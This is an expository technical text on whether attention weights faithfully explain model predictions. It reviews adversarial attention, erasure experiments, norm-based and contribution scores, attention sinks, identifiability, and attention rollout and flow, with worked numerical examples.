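| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
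| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with the weights it learned for itself, so the recurrent network's weights must contain some information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were usually much less useful. The clearest comparison is on IMDb, where the adversary still had an F1 score of 0.905 on the task, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because that adversary's own score had already dropped to 0.690. On anemia, the adversary's weights were as useful as the originals, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the few telltale words in these texts and the large share of positive cases.

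The test shows that learned weights tend to fall on useful words, but it does not quite show that the recurrent network relied on those words. The adversary could store the information from "waste" in its vector at "was" and attend there. Its weights would then be a poor guide for a network that receives only the word "was", even though they would correctly show which vector the adversary used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that learned attention captures something meaningful about the relation between words and predictions, but that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from it should be cautious because adversaries exist.

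### Erasing items inside the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, a narrower question than whether it reflects the importance of words in the text. They call this "the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet". To erase a vector, they set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. The other vectors didn't change, so they kept any information they had already picked up from the erased position.

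Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes. Some attended to words directly, while others first combined the words of each sentence into one vector and then attended to the sentences. In the recurrent networks that attended to sentences, erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Erasing that sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight.

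Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic. In that case no single erasure changes the decision, for the same reason that leave-one-out gives zero to both "superb" and "delightful". They therefore also erased items cumulatively, starting with the largest attention weight, until the decision changed. If attention ranks items well, this should take few erasures. They compared this ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a part that mixes information between positions before the attention layer), the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

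Attention did better than gradients at picking a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the top item by attention changed the decision more often than erasing the top item by gradient. The advantage of gradients came from cases that needed several erasures. These results fit the paper's summary that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Neither ranking necessarily finds the smallest set of items whose erasure changes the decision, so these comparisons can show that attention missed a shorter explanation but not how short the best one would be.

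When attention ranged over words, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a very large share of the items before a recurrent network's decision changed. The share fell when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. It fell further in models with no encoder, where attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better.

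### Why recurrence weakens the link

Each vector in a recurrent network also holds information from other words, so erasing the vector at "waste" removes only part of that word's influence. This mixing explains why the choice of encoder mattered so much in Serrano and Smith's experiments and why gradients differ from attention in the formula above.

Mixing can also make the vectors resemble one another. If every position had the same vector $h$, the weighted sum would be $h$ whatever the weights, so changing the attention could not affect the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this using what they call conicity, the cosine of the angle between each vector and the average vector, averaged over the text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across 14 sets of networks and tasks, compared with 0.02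 to 0.30 for random directions.

These values are well above chance but still short of the extreme case, since a cosine of 0.77 is an angle of about 40 degrees. Similarity alone also doesn't predict where attention and gradients disagree. Networks trained on tweets about drug side effects had the same conicity as those trained on 20 Newsgroups, 0.77, yet Jain and Wallace found a correlation of 0.45 between attention and gradients for the tweets, among their highest for recurrent networks. The conicity and correlation figures come from separately trained networks, so this comparison is only rough.

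Stronger evidence comes from changing the similarity. Mohankumar and colleagues penalized high conicity during training, which reduced conicity by 71 to 93%. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output much more, and on several datasets the decision changed after far fewer erasures. Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the stories that require two facts, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on the sentence pairs. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the ordinary networks' accuracy, though it dropped from 63.1 to 58.2% on the news questions. The penalty probably also makes each vector more specific to its own word, so the experiment does not separate the effect of similarity from that of mixing.

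The penalty also reduced attention to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary network, but only 3.1% with the penalty. Heavy attention to a full stop looks implausible as an explanation but could be faithful, because the network may be using the vector there as a summary of the sentence. In that case, it would be a mistake to read the weight as a measure of how much the punctuation mark itself mattered.

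### What survives of each premise

The premise about agreement depends on the other measures agreeing with each other. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* with five widely used scoring methods, two of which approximate Shapley values. For recurrent networks that judged film reviews, Kendall's tau was 0.44 to 0.97 between the five methods, but only 0.11 to 0.25 between attention and those methods. In this setting, attention agreed with the other methods less than they agreed with each other, as Jain and Wallace had found.

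The results were different for DistilBERT, a small Transformer. Attention weights, now combined across layers, correlated with the other methods at 0.05 to 0.27, but most of the other methods agreed no better with one another. Even the two approximations of Shapley values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18. Part of this low agreement again comes from the difficulty with ranks. For a sentence that compares a film to an insurance commercial, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average correlation was 0.01. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other scores. They propose that people instead check whether explanations match their intuition for the use at hand, but that tests plausibility and can't replace a test of faithfulness.

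We also learn little from disagreement between two methods that measure different things. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement is informative only if the methods share, among other things, the same payoff function and the same way of altering the input. Attention weights have no payoff function. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore good evidence against using attention to predict the effect of deletion, which is how many readers interpret highlighted text. It is weaker evidence against the claim that attention describes some part of the network's processing.

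Tests designed for faithfulness can also conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One criterion keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and another deletes them and checks whether it changes. A highlight on "superb" alone passes the first check and fails the second, because "delightful" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that one has to justify a criterion by what the explanation is for.

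An explanation doesn't in general have to be exclusive, because a prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. The trained adversaries don't show otherwise, because they are different networks. Two networks can make the same prediction by relying on different words, so the attention weights of one don't show that the other's are wrong. Attention should still meet a weaker requirement, that changing the weights within one network changes its output. If it doesn't, a large weight is no evidence that the prediction depended on the network attending to that word.

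Attention meets this weaker requirement in some tasks but not in others. Bibal and colleagues cite experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the weights made little difference when the input was a single text but clearly hurt performance in translation and in tasks with two texts. The evidence from 2019 comes mostly from recurrent classifiers. However, Dangal and Shakya (*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, 2026) likewise found that raising attention to function words and punctuation by 16 to 24% in small language models had little overall benefit.

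People still reply that attention is one explanation among several. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats this to defend attention scores over the sentences of a legal case, then removes the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes. Removing them provides the evidence that they mattered. But even as one explanation among several, attention scores can miss words that matter, because a model can give low attention to words it relies on.

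## Why a large attention weight can carry little

A word can receive a large attention weight yet contribute almost nothing. In a Transformer, position $j$ contributes its attention weight times its transformed value vector, $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, so a short vector can offset a large weight.

Suppose a head reads three positions with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the vectors $f(x_j)$ have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 2. Multiplying each vector by its weight gives contributions with lengths of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10. The first position has 80% of the weight but only 17% of the summed length, less than the 21% from the third position, which has 5% of the weight.

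Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure a contribution by its length, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$, and call this norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths of $f(x_j)$ was on average 22% of their mean. This variation matters mainly because it is closely related to the weights for some tokens.

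### Separator tokens in BERT

Text given to BERT has a separator token after each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who found that attention heads often put very large weights on separators, but that changing these weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when nothing in the text is relevant to the head's function.

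In 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators contributed little despite their large attention weights, because their vectors tended to be shortest where their weights were largest. Spearman's rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors therefore do not systematically offset large weights on ordinary words.

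In BERT, the rank correlation between a word's rarity and the average length of its vector was 0.75, but the correlation between its rarity and its average attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. So common words contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are shorter, and a text coloured by attention weights will tend to overstate their contribution. In a German–English translation system, where the correct word matches were known, Kobayashi and colleagues also matched words across the two languages more accurately with contribution lengths than with attention weights.

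### Contributions that cancel

A contribution's length doesn't reflect its direction, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. In the example above, suppose the third contribution points opposite to the second, and the first is at right angles to both. We can then write the three contributions as (0, 0.08), (0.30, 0) and (−0.10, 0), which add up to (0.20, 0.08). The third position has 21% of the summed length, but it only cancels a third of the second position's contribution.

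Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by measuring how far each contribution extends along the output:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{y_i \cdot \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{i,j}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert y_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(y_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

These scores sum to 1, and a contribution that opposes the output gets a negative score. In the example, the scores are 0.14, 1.29 and −0.43. The same formula works for a whole layer if $y_i$ is the sum over all heads.

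In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in these scores for tokens other than the first. Multiplying the weights by the lengths raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosines instead raised it to 83%, so direction mattered more than length. For the first token, attention weights alone explained only 8%.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also compared several scores by setting value vectors to zero in every layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse. Contribution weights were best at identifying which vectors the models needed and which they could do without, and attention weights were worst. But the main comparison left out attention sinks, and the test removes the same vectors that the score measures. The test doesn't measure how well the score would predict the effect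 of deleting a word from the text.

Removing a position with a score near zero can also change the head's output substantially. If two contributions of length 3 cancel exactly and a third of length 1 is at right angles to them, the formula gives the first two a score of 0. Yet removing either one would change the output by three times the output's original length. Norm-based analysis would give them 43% each, which better indicates the effect of removing them but less accurately describes what ended up in the output.

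Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had already objected that lengths ignore direction. They also point out that a few entries of a vector can be far larger than the rest and dominate its length once squared. Their score measures how close each contribution is to the output of the attention block, using the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. They then combine these scores across all the layers.

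### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an early example of attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews over 200 studies and describes sinks in many kinds of Transformer. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Delimiters can also be sinks, and so can patches of plain background in image models.

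The usual explanation is that the softmax forces the weights to sum to 1. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of the text. If that token has a tiny value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the position that is reading. If the head spread its weight over all the words, it would add an average of their value vectors. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks in general keep the vectors at different positions from mixing too much.

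*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a single layer of softmax attention needs a sink for a simple task of this kind. At one marked position, the layer must output the average of the tokens so far, and at every other position it must output zero. If the layer put much of its weight on ordinary tokens at an unmarked position, those tokens would need value vectors near zero for the output to be zero on every text. The layer would then have nothing to average at the marked position. So to do the task well, the layer must put almost all its weight on the first token at every unmarked position.

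For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears at one position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also shows that the task can be solved without a sink if the weights don't have to sum to 1. The task is artificial, but real heads behave similarly. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

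A position with a short value vector can still receive a large weight, because the weight depends on its key. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's keys are also unusually short, but they point close enough to the queries' direction to produce large dot products.

The first position in a decoder is special because it can attend only to itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) applies the same restriction to the sixteenth position in Llama-2-7B. This raised the share of heads giving that position an average weight above 0.2 from 0.9% to 92.5%. But the artificial sink was weaker than the natural one. Only 1% of heads gave it an average weight above 0.5, compared with 54% for the first token.

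In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured sinks in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models. The median length of the sink's value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head. The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times shorter, but a ratio of 0.05 would be 20 times shorter.

Even so, a sink can contribute more than any other single position. Suppose the first of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while the other 999 share the remaining weight and have value vectors of length 1. The sink's contribution has a length of 0.09, and the others average about 0.0001. Mudarisov and colleagues counted how often each position made the longest contribution. The first token ranked first in about 51% of heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Norm-based analysis makes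 sinks look less important than attention weights do, but it may still rank them first.

### Whether sinks do any work

If a sink only keeps a head's output small, removing the sink's value vector should barely affect performance. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head barely reduced performance. Doing so only in heads with a sink weight above 0.75 left performance about the same or slightly better.

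Cunningham and Muça Cirone disagree that sinks are passive. The more they shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the more perplexity rose. They attribute this to the vector's direction. The value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point slightly the same way (with a cosine of about 0.2 between them), so many small weights can add up to an unwanted shift in that direction. The sink's vector points slightly the other way (with a cosine of about −0.2) and offsets part of the shift. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that sinks point away from other tokens in all five of their models.

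Suppose the average value vector of the other tokens has a component of 1 along some axis, and the sink's value vector has a component of −0.1 along the same axis. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the sink, the output along that axis is $(1-\alpha) - 0.1\alpha$. This is zero when $\alpha$ is about 0.91, so the output is smallest before the sink has all the weight. The value vectors of real sinks point only partly opposite to those of the other tokens and can't cancel them completely, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that outputs were shortest at sink weights well below 1.

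The two experiments may not contradict each other, since perplexity can rise a little without much effect on other measures of performance. The dispute also doesn't matter much for relevance scores. The first position attends only to itself, so the sink's value vector is the same for every text that starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token. That vector may affect the output, but it contains no information about the words that follow.

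The weight on a sink can matter even if its value vector does not, because the head would otherwise give that weight to other positions. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching off the head, at least in the layers tested. Someone who altered the weight on the first token and saw the output change could wrongly conclude that the model had used that token's content.

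Some sinks do pass on a substantial vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in image models, where every position can attend to every other. The two kinds look alike in a plot of attention weights. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, and setting them to zero changed the model's final vectors very little. The other kind had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to many positions. Setting these value vectors to zero changed the final vectors substantially, but replacing them with sink vectors from a different image had a much smaller effect, which suggests that even these sinks passed on little that was specific to the image.

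Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish sinks by the length of their value vectors. They trained a classifier that uses the largest average attention weights in each head to detect false answers. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors. They caution that this correlation does not show that the sinks cause false answers.

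### Weights that the output does not determine

A head passes on only the sum of its contributions, and different weights can give the same sum. For example, if three value vectors have the single entries 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give $0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2$, and weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 give $0.49 + 0.04 + 1.47 = 2$. The rest of the network receives a 2 in each case, so nothing it does with this output can depend on whether the middle position had most of the weight or almost none.

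*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that this happens whenever a text is long enough. The count works as it did for the 179 weights of a film review, except that a change must now preserve all $d_v$ entries of the weighted sum of value vectors instead of a single number. For a text of $n$ tokens, this leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights one token assigns. Since every softmax weight is above zero, a small enough change also keeps them all positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so there are at least 63 independent ways to change the weights for a text of 128 tokens and at least 447 for a text of 512.

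However, the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues consider how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them. The matches between queries and keys form a table with one row per reader and one column per position read. If the keys have $d_k$ entries, the table has a rank of at most $d_k$, meaning that every row is a combination of the same $d_k$ or fewer rows. Most tables of alternative weights would require matches of higher rank, so no queries and keys of that size can produce them.

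Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, but not always unique. They propose either shortening the keys, which further restricts the possible weights, or lengthening the value vectors. If value vectors had as many entries as the token vectors, 512 in the original Transformer, the output could determine the weights for texts of up to 512 tokens. Models with such changes performed about as well as ordinary ones on ten text classification datasets.

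The reply resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained network would produce. The reply matters if one asks whether the model could have given the same output with other weights. But we can read the weights in the actual run directly from the head. Non-identifiability means only that the output doesn't depend on every detail of them.

### Effective and efficient attention

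Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each reader's list of weights into two perpendicular components. One lies in the null space, which contains all the changes to the weights that leave the output the same. They call the other effective attention. For the values 1, 2 and 3, effective attention is always a multiple of (1, 2, 3). If the output is 2, it is (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), whichever weights the head used. These numbers sum to 6/7 rather than 1, and in other cases some can be negative.

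In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the two became less correlated as texts got longer. Ordinary attention peaked on separators in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers, but effective attention had neither peak. This fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found. If a separator's value vector were exactly zero, changing its weight would have no effect on the output, so all of that weight would belong to the null space.

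Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* that weights are easiest to interpret if they form a probability distribution. Their version, efficient attention, removes only changes that leave the output and the sum of the weights unchanged, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. They also offer a proof that none of these weights can be negative, but the last row of this table is a counterexample. The value vectors are again 1, 2 and 3.

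| Weights used by the head | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.33, −0.09 |

Naim and Asher found that replacing attention weights with efficient attention left predictions almost unchanged on four text datasets, as the algebra implies. They also found that efficient attention was often fairly uniform, and suggested that this may be why the equal weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments performed so well.

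Both corrections make the weights unique by discarding information about what the head did. We can compute either correction from the value vectors and the output alone, so we can't use either to tell whether the head attended to the middle position in the first two rows. In the last row, the first position supplies 0.9 of the 1.15 output, yet effective attention ranks it last. The example is extreme because three tokens share a single dimension, and a head with 64 dimensions loses less. Contributions, which are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.15 in the last row, avoid the problem because they keep the weights the head used.

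## Following attention through the layers: rollout and maximum flow

A contribution measures what one position passes to another within a single layer, but a relevance score has to cover the whole network. This is hard because positions above the first layer already hold a mixture of information from different tokens.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the original token remains at each position in BERT. They measured how strongly the vector at a position responds to small changes in each input token, and took each token's share of the total. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions. A learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest token in the sentence, still identified the right token for 93% of positions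 in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for turning attention between positions into scores for input tokens. Both methods use the same graph.

### The attention graph

The attention graph has one node per token at the input and one per token after each layer. Edges connect each node to the nodes it attends to in the layer below. Each edge's weight is based on the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads.

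The residual connection also has to appear in the graph, because each position keeps its old vector. Abnar and Zuidema describe a layer as $V' = V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $V$ holds the vectors, $W$ is the matrix of averaged attention weights with one row per reader, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $W + I$ sum to 2, so they divide by 2:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Half of every reader's weight now goes to its own earlier node, and attention divides up the other half.

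Suppose a decoder has three tokens, a, b and c, and two layers, and we read the output at c. After the adjustment, the two layers have these weights, with one row for each of the readers a, b and c:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the adjustment, c's attention weights in the second layer were 0.1 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for itself.

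### Multiplying weights or limiting flow

Attention rollout treats each edge weight as the proportion of a node's information that comes from the node below. To find how much of token a reaches c along one path, we multiply the weights on that path, and then we add the results for all paths from a to c. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers does this for every pair of positions at once:

$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

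Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the output, which is the most that can pass if no edge carries more than its capacity and every node in between passes on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest edge. Paths that share an edge also share its capacity, so in general we can't add up the amounts that each path could carry alone. With two layers, the paths from one token to c have no edges in common, so we can add these amounts.

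| Path from input to output | Edge weights | Product (rollout) | Narrowest edge (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → a → c | 1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a → b → c | 0.4, 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| a → c → c | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Total for a | | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| b → b → c | 0.6, 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| b → c → c | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Total for b | | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| c → c → c | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
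| Total for c | | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Token a receives only a tenth of c's attention in the last layer but a quarter of the rollout, mostly because c attends to b, and b attended to a in an earlier layer.

The rollout scores sum to 1, whereas the flow scores sum to 1.75. Attention flow is computed for each token separately, with the full capacity of every edge available, so the edge from b to c counts as 0.35 for a and again as 0.35 for b. A flow score is therefore an upper limit on how much of a token could have got through, not a share. Counting edges repeatedly also brings the scores closer together. Abnar and Zuidema found that attention flow tends to pick out a set of important tokens without distinguishing sharply among them, while rollout is more concentrated.

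Rollout is also much faster than attention flow. For one output position, its running time grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens. The running time of attention flow grows with the square of the number of layers times the fourth power of the number of tokens. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies rollout's running time by 100 and attention flow's by 10,000. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, left attention flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

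### What the graph leaves out

Both methods use only attention weights and leave out value vectors and feed-forward blocks. An attention sink therefore counts at its full weight even if its value vector is near zero. Both methods also average the heads, whether informative or not. Abnar and Zuidema allow for studying one head at a time, using that head's weights in its own layer but the combined weights of all heads in the layers below, because those layers have already mixed the heads' outputs.

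Chefer and colleagues object that rollout combines attention linearly across layers, though the network does not, and that it often highlights irrelevant tokens. Because no edge weight is negative, contributions that cancel in the network add up in rollout. The scores also don't depend on which answer is being explained. If a review contains both "superb" and "tedious", rollout gives the same scores whether we ask what supported a positive verdict or a negative one.

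The equal split between attention and the residual connection is a further assumption. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the vector that a position receives from other positions with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. On average, the other positions supplied 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in the similar model RoBERTa-base, while the equal split implies about 48%. The share in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no constant would fit every position. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 30.6% that Brunner and colleagues found for a position's own token after a single layer. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the lengths of vectors in the attention block, while Brunner and colleagues measured sensitivity to small changes and included the feed-forward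 block.

The split between attention and the residual connection can change which token comes first, even when the attention weights stay the same. In the three-token network, ignoring the residual connection puts a first, with rollout scores of 0.70 for a, 0.26 for b and 0.04 for c. The equal split puts b first. If attention gets only a fifth of the weight, which is closer to the measurements in BERT, the scores are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.71, and c is first.

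### The verb agreement experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a task with a clear right answer. Given the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", a model has to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. It should rely on "key" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinets". They trained an encoder with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer to make this prediction from an added classification token, and it was right 96% of the time.

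To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a symbol for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. This test, which they call blank-out, is a form of leave-one-out. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the blank-out scores and the attention-based scores at the classification token, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
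|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, where people usually look, both methods predicted the effect of replacing a word far better than attention weights did. But for this model, attention weights in the first layer, a much simpler score that doesn't combine layers, did almost as well as the two methods, at 0.69. One couldn't have known this without running the blank-out test. The result fits the idea that mixing is the problem, since positions in the first layer still stand for single tokens.

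The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first layer is odd, because rollout and attention flow differ from attention weights there only in the residual adjustment. For the classification token, the adjustment halves all the weights and adds 0.5 to its own, which leaves the other tokens in the same order. The entire drop must therefore come from the classification token moving up in its own ranking. In a text of ten tokens, moving one token from last place to first can lower a perfect correlation to 0.45. The token's own share shrinks in higher layers, so part of the later rise to 0.71 probably reflects this one token's position rather than a better ranking of the words.

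Rollout and attention flow had a smaller advantage over attention weights in their correlations with gradients. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.46 for attention weights, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for attention flow.

Both methods gave high scores to "article" and "systems" in "the article on NNP large systems" (NNP stands for a name), a sentence that the model got right. "Article" is evidence for a singular verb and "systems" is evidence against it, but neither method shows the difference. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how a pretrained BERT fills in a hidden pronoun. For "The author talked to Sara about [hidden] book", rollout and attention flow both agreed with the model's preference between "his" and "her". For "Mary convinced John of [hidden] love", only attention flow agreed.

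### Sentiment and other tasks

The results for verb agreement don't hold for sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema compared last-layer scores with gradients for 100 sentences, using a DistilBERT model that another team had trained to judge film reviews. The correlations were all close to zero, at 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow. The differences are too small to favour any method.

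The choice of task may partly explain the contrast. In most agreement sentences, one noun determines the answer and nothing can replace it, so removal and attention have a good chance of identifying the same word. A review often contains several words that would each be enough to determine the answer. However, the two experiments also used different networks, and there is no blank-out result for DistilBERT to compare.

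Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, found an equally poor match on the larger BERT-base. They compared rollout with gradients multiplied by the input on film reviews, sentence pairs where the model judges whether one follows from the other, and hate speech. The average rank correlations were −0.24, −0.05 and 0.13, no better overall than when they left out the residual connection. When they kept the attention weights but replaced the equal split with shares measured at each position, the correlations rose to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.53. When they also replaced the attention weights with scores based on the vectors that positions pass on, the correlations rose to between 0.72 and 0.78. They still multiplied the matrices layer by layer, so the poor results seem to come mainly from the numbers in the matrices and less from the multiplication. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026),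 in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, likewise found in ten decoder models that measured residual shares brought rollout's average profile over positions much closer to that of blank-out.

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) tested the scores by masking. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the resulting drop in the probability of the model's prediction. A larger drop means that the method found tokens the model needed. They used a variant of attention flow that always has a unique solution, which the original need not have, and included KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values:

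| Dataset | Attention weights | Rollout | Attention flow | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.382 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.385 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.374 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.351 |

On every dataset except IMDb, rollout did worse than plain attention weights and attention flow did better. So combining the layers can make the scores worse if it multiplies the wrong numbers. Attention flow compared surprisingly well with KernelSHAP, which is itself a removal method and should have an advantage in this kind of test. However, masking up to nine tenths of a text produces strange inputs, and the model's reaction to them affects every figure in the table.

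### What a deep rollout still distinguishes

Each row of a rollout matrix describes one output position. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, by Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), shows that these rows can become almost identical in a deep network, even though one would expect different positions to draw on different tokens. Each row of $A_2A_1$ is a weighted average of the rows of $A_1$, so the rows tend to become more alike with each multiplication.

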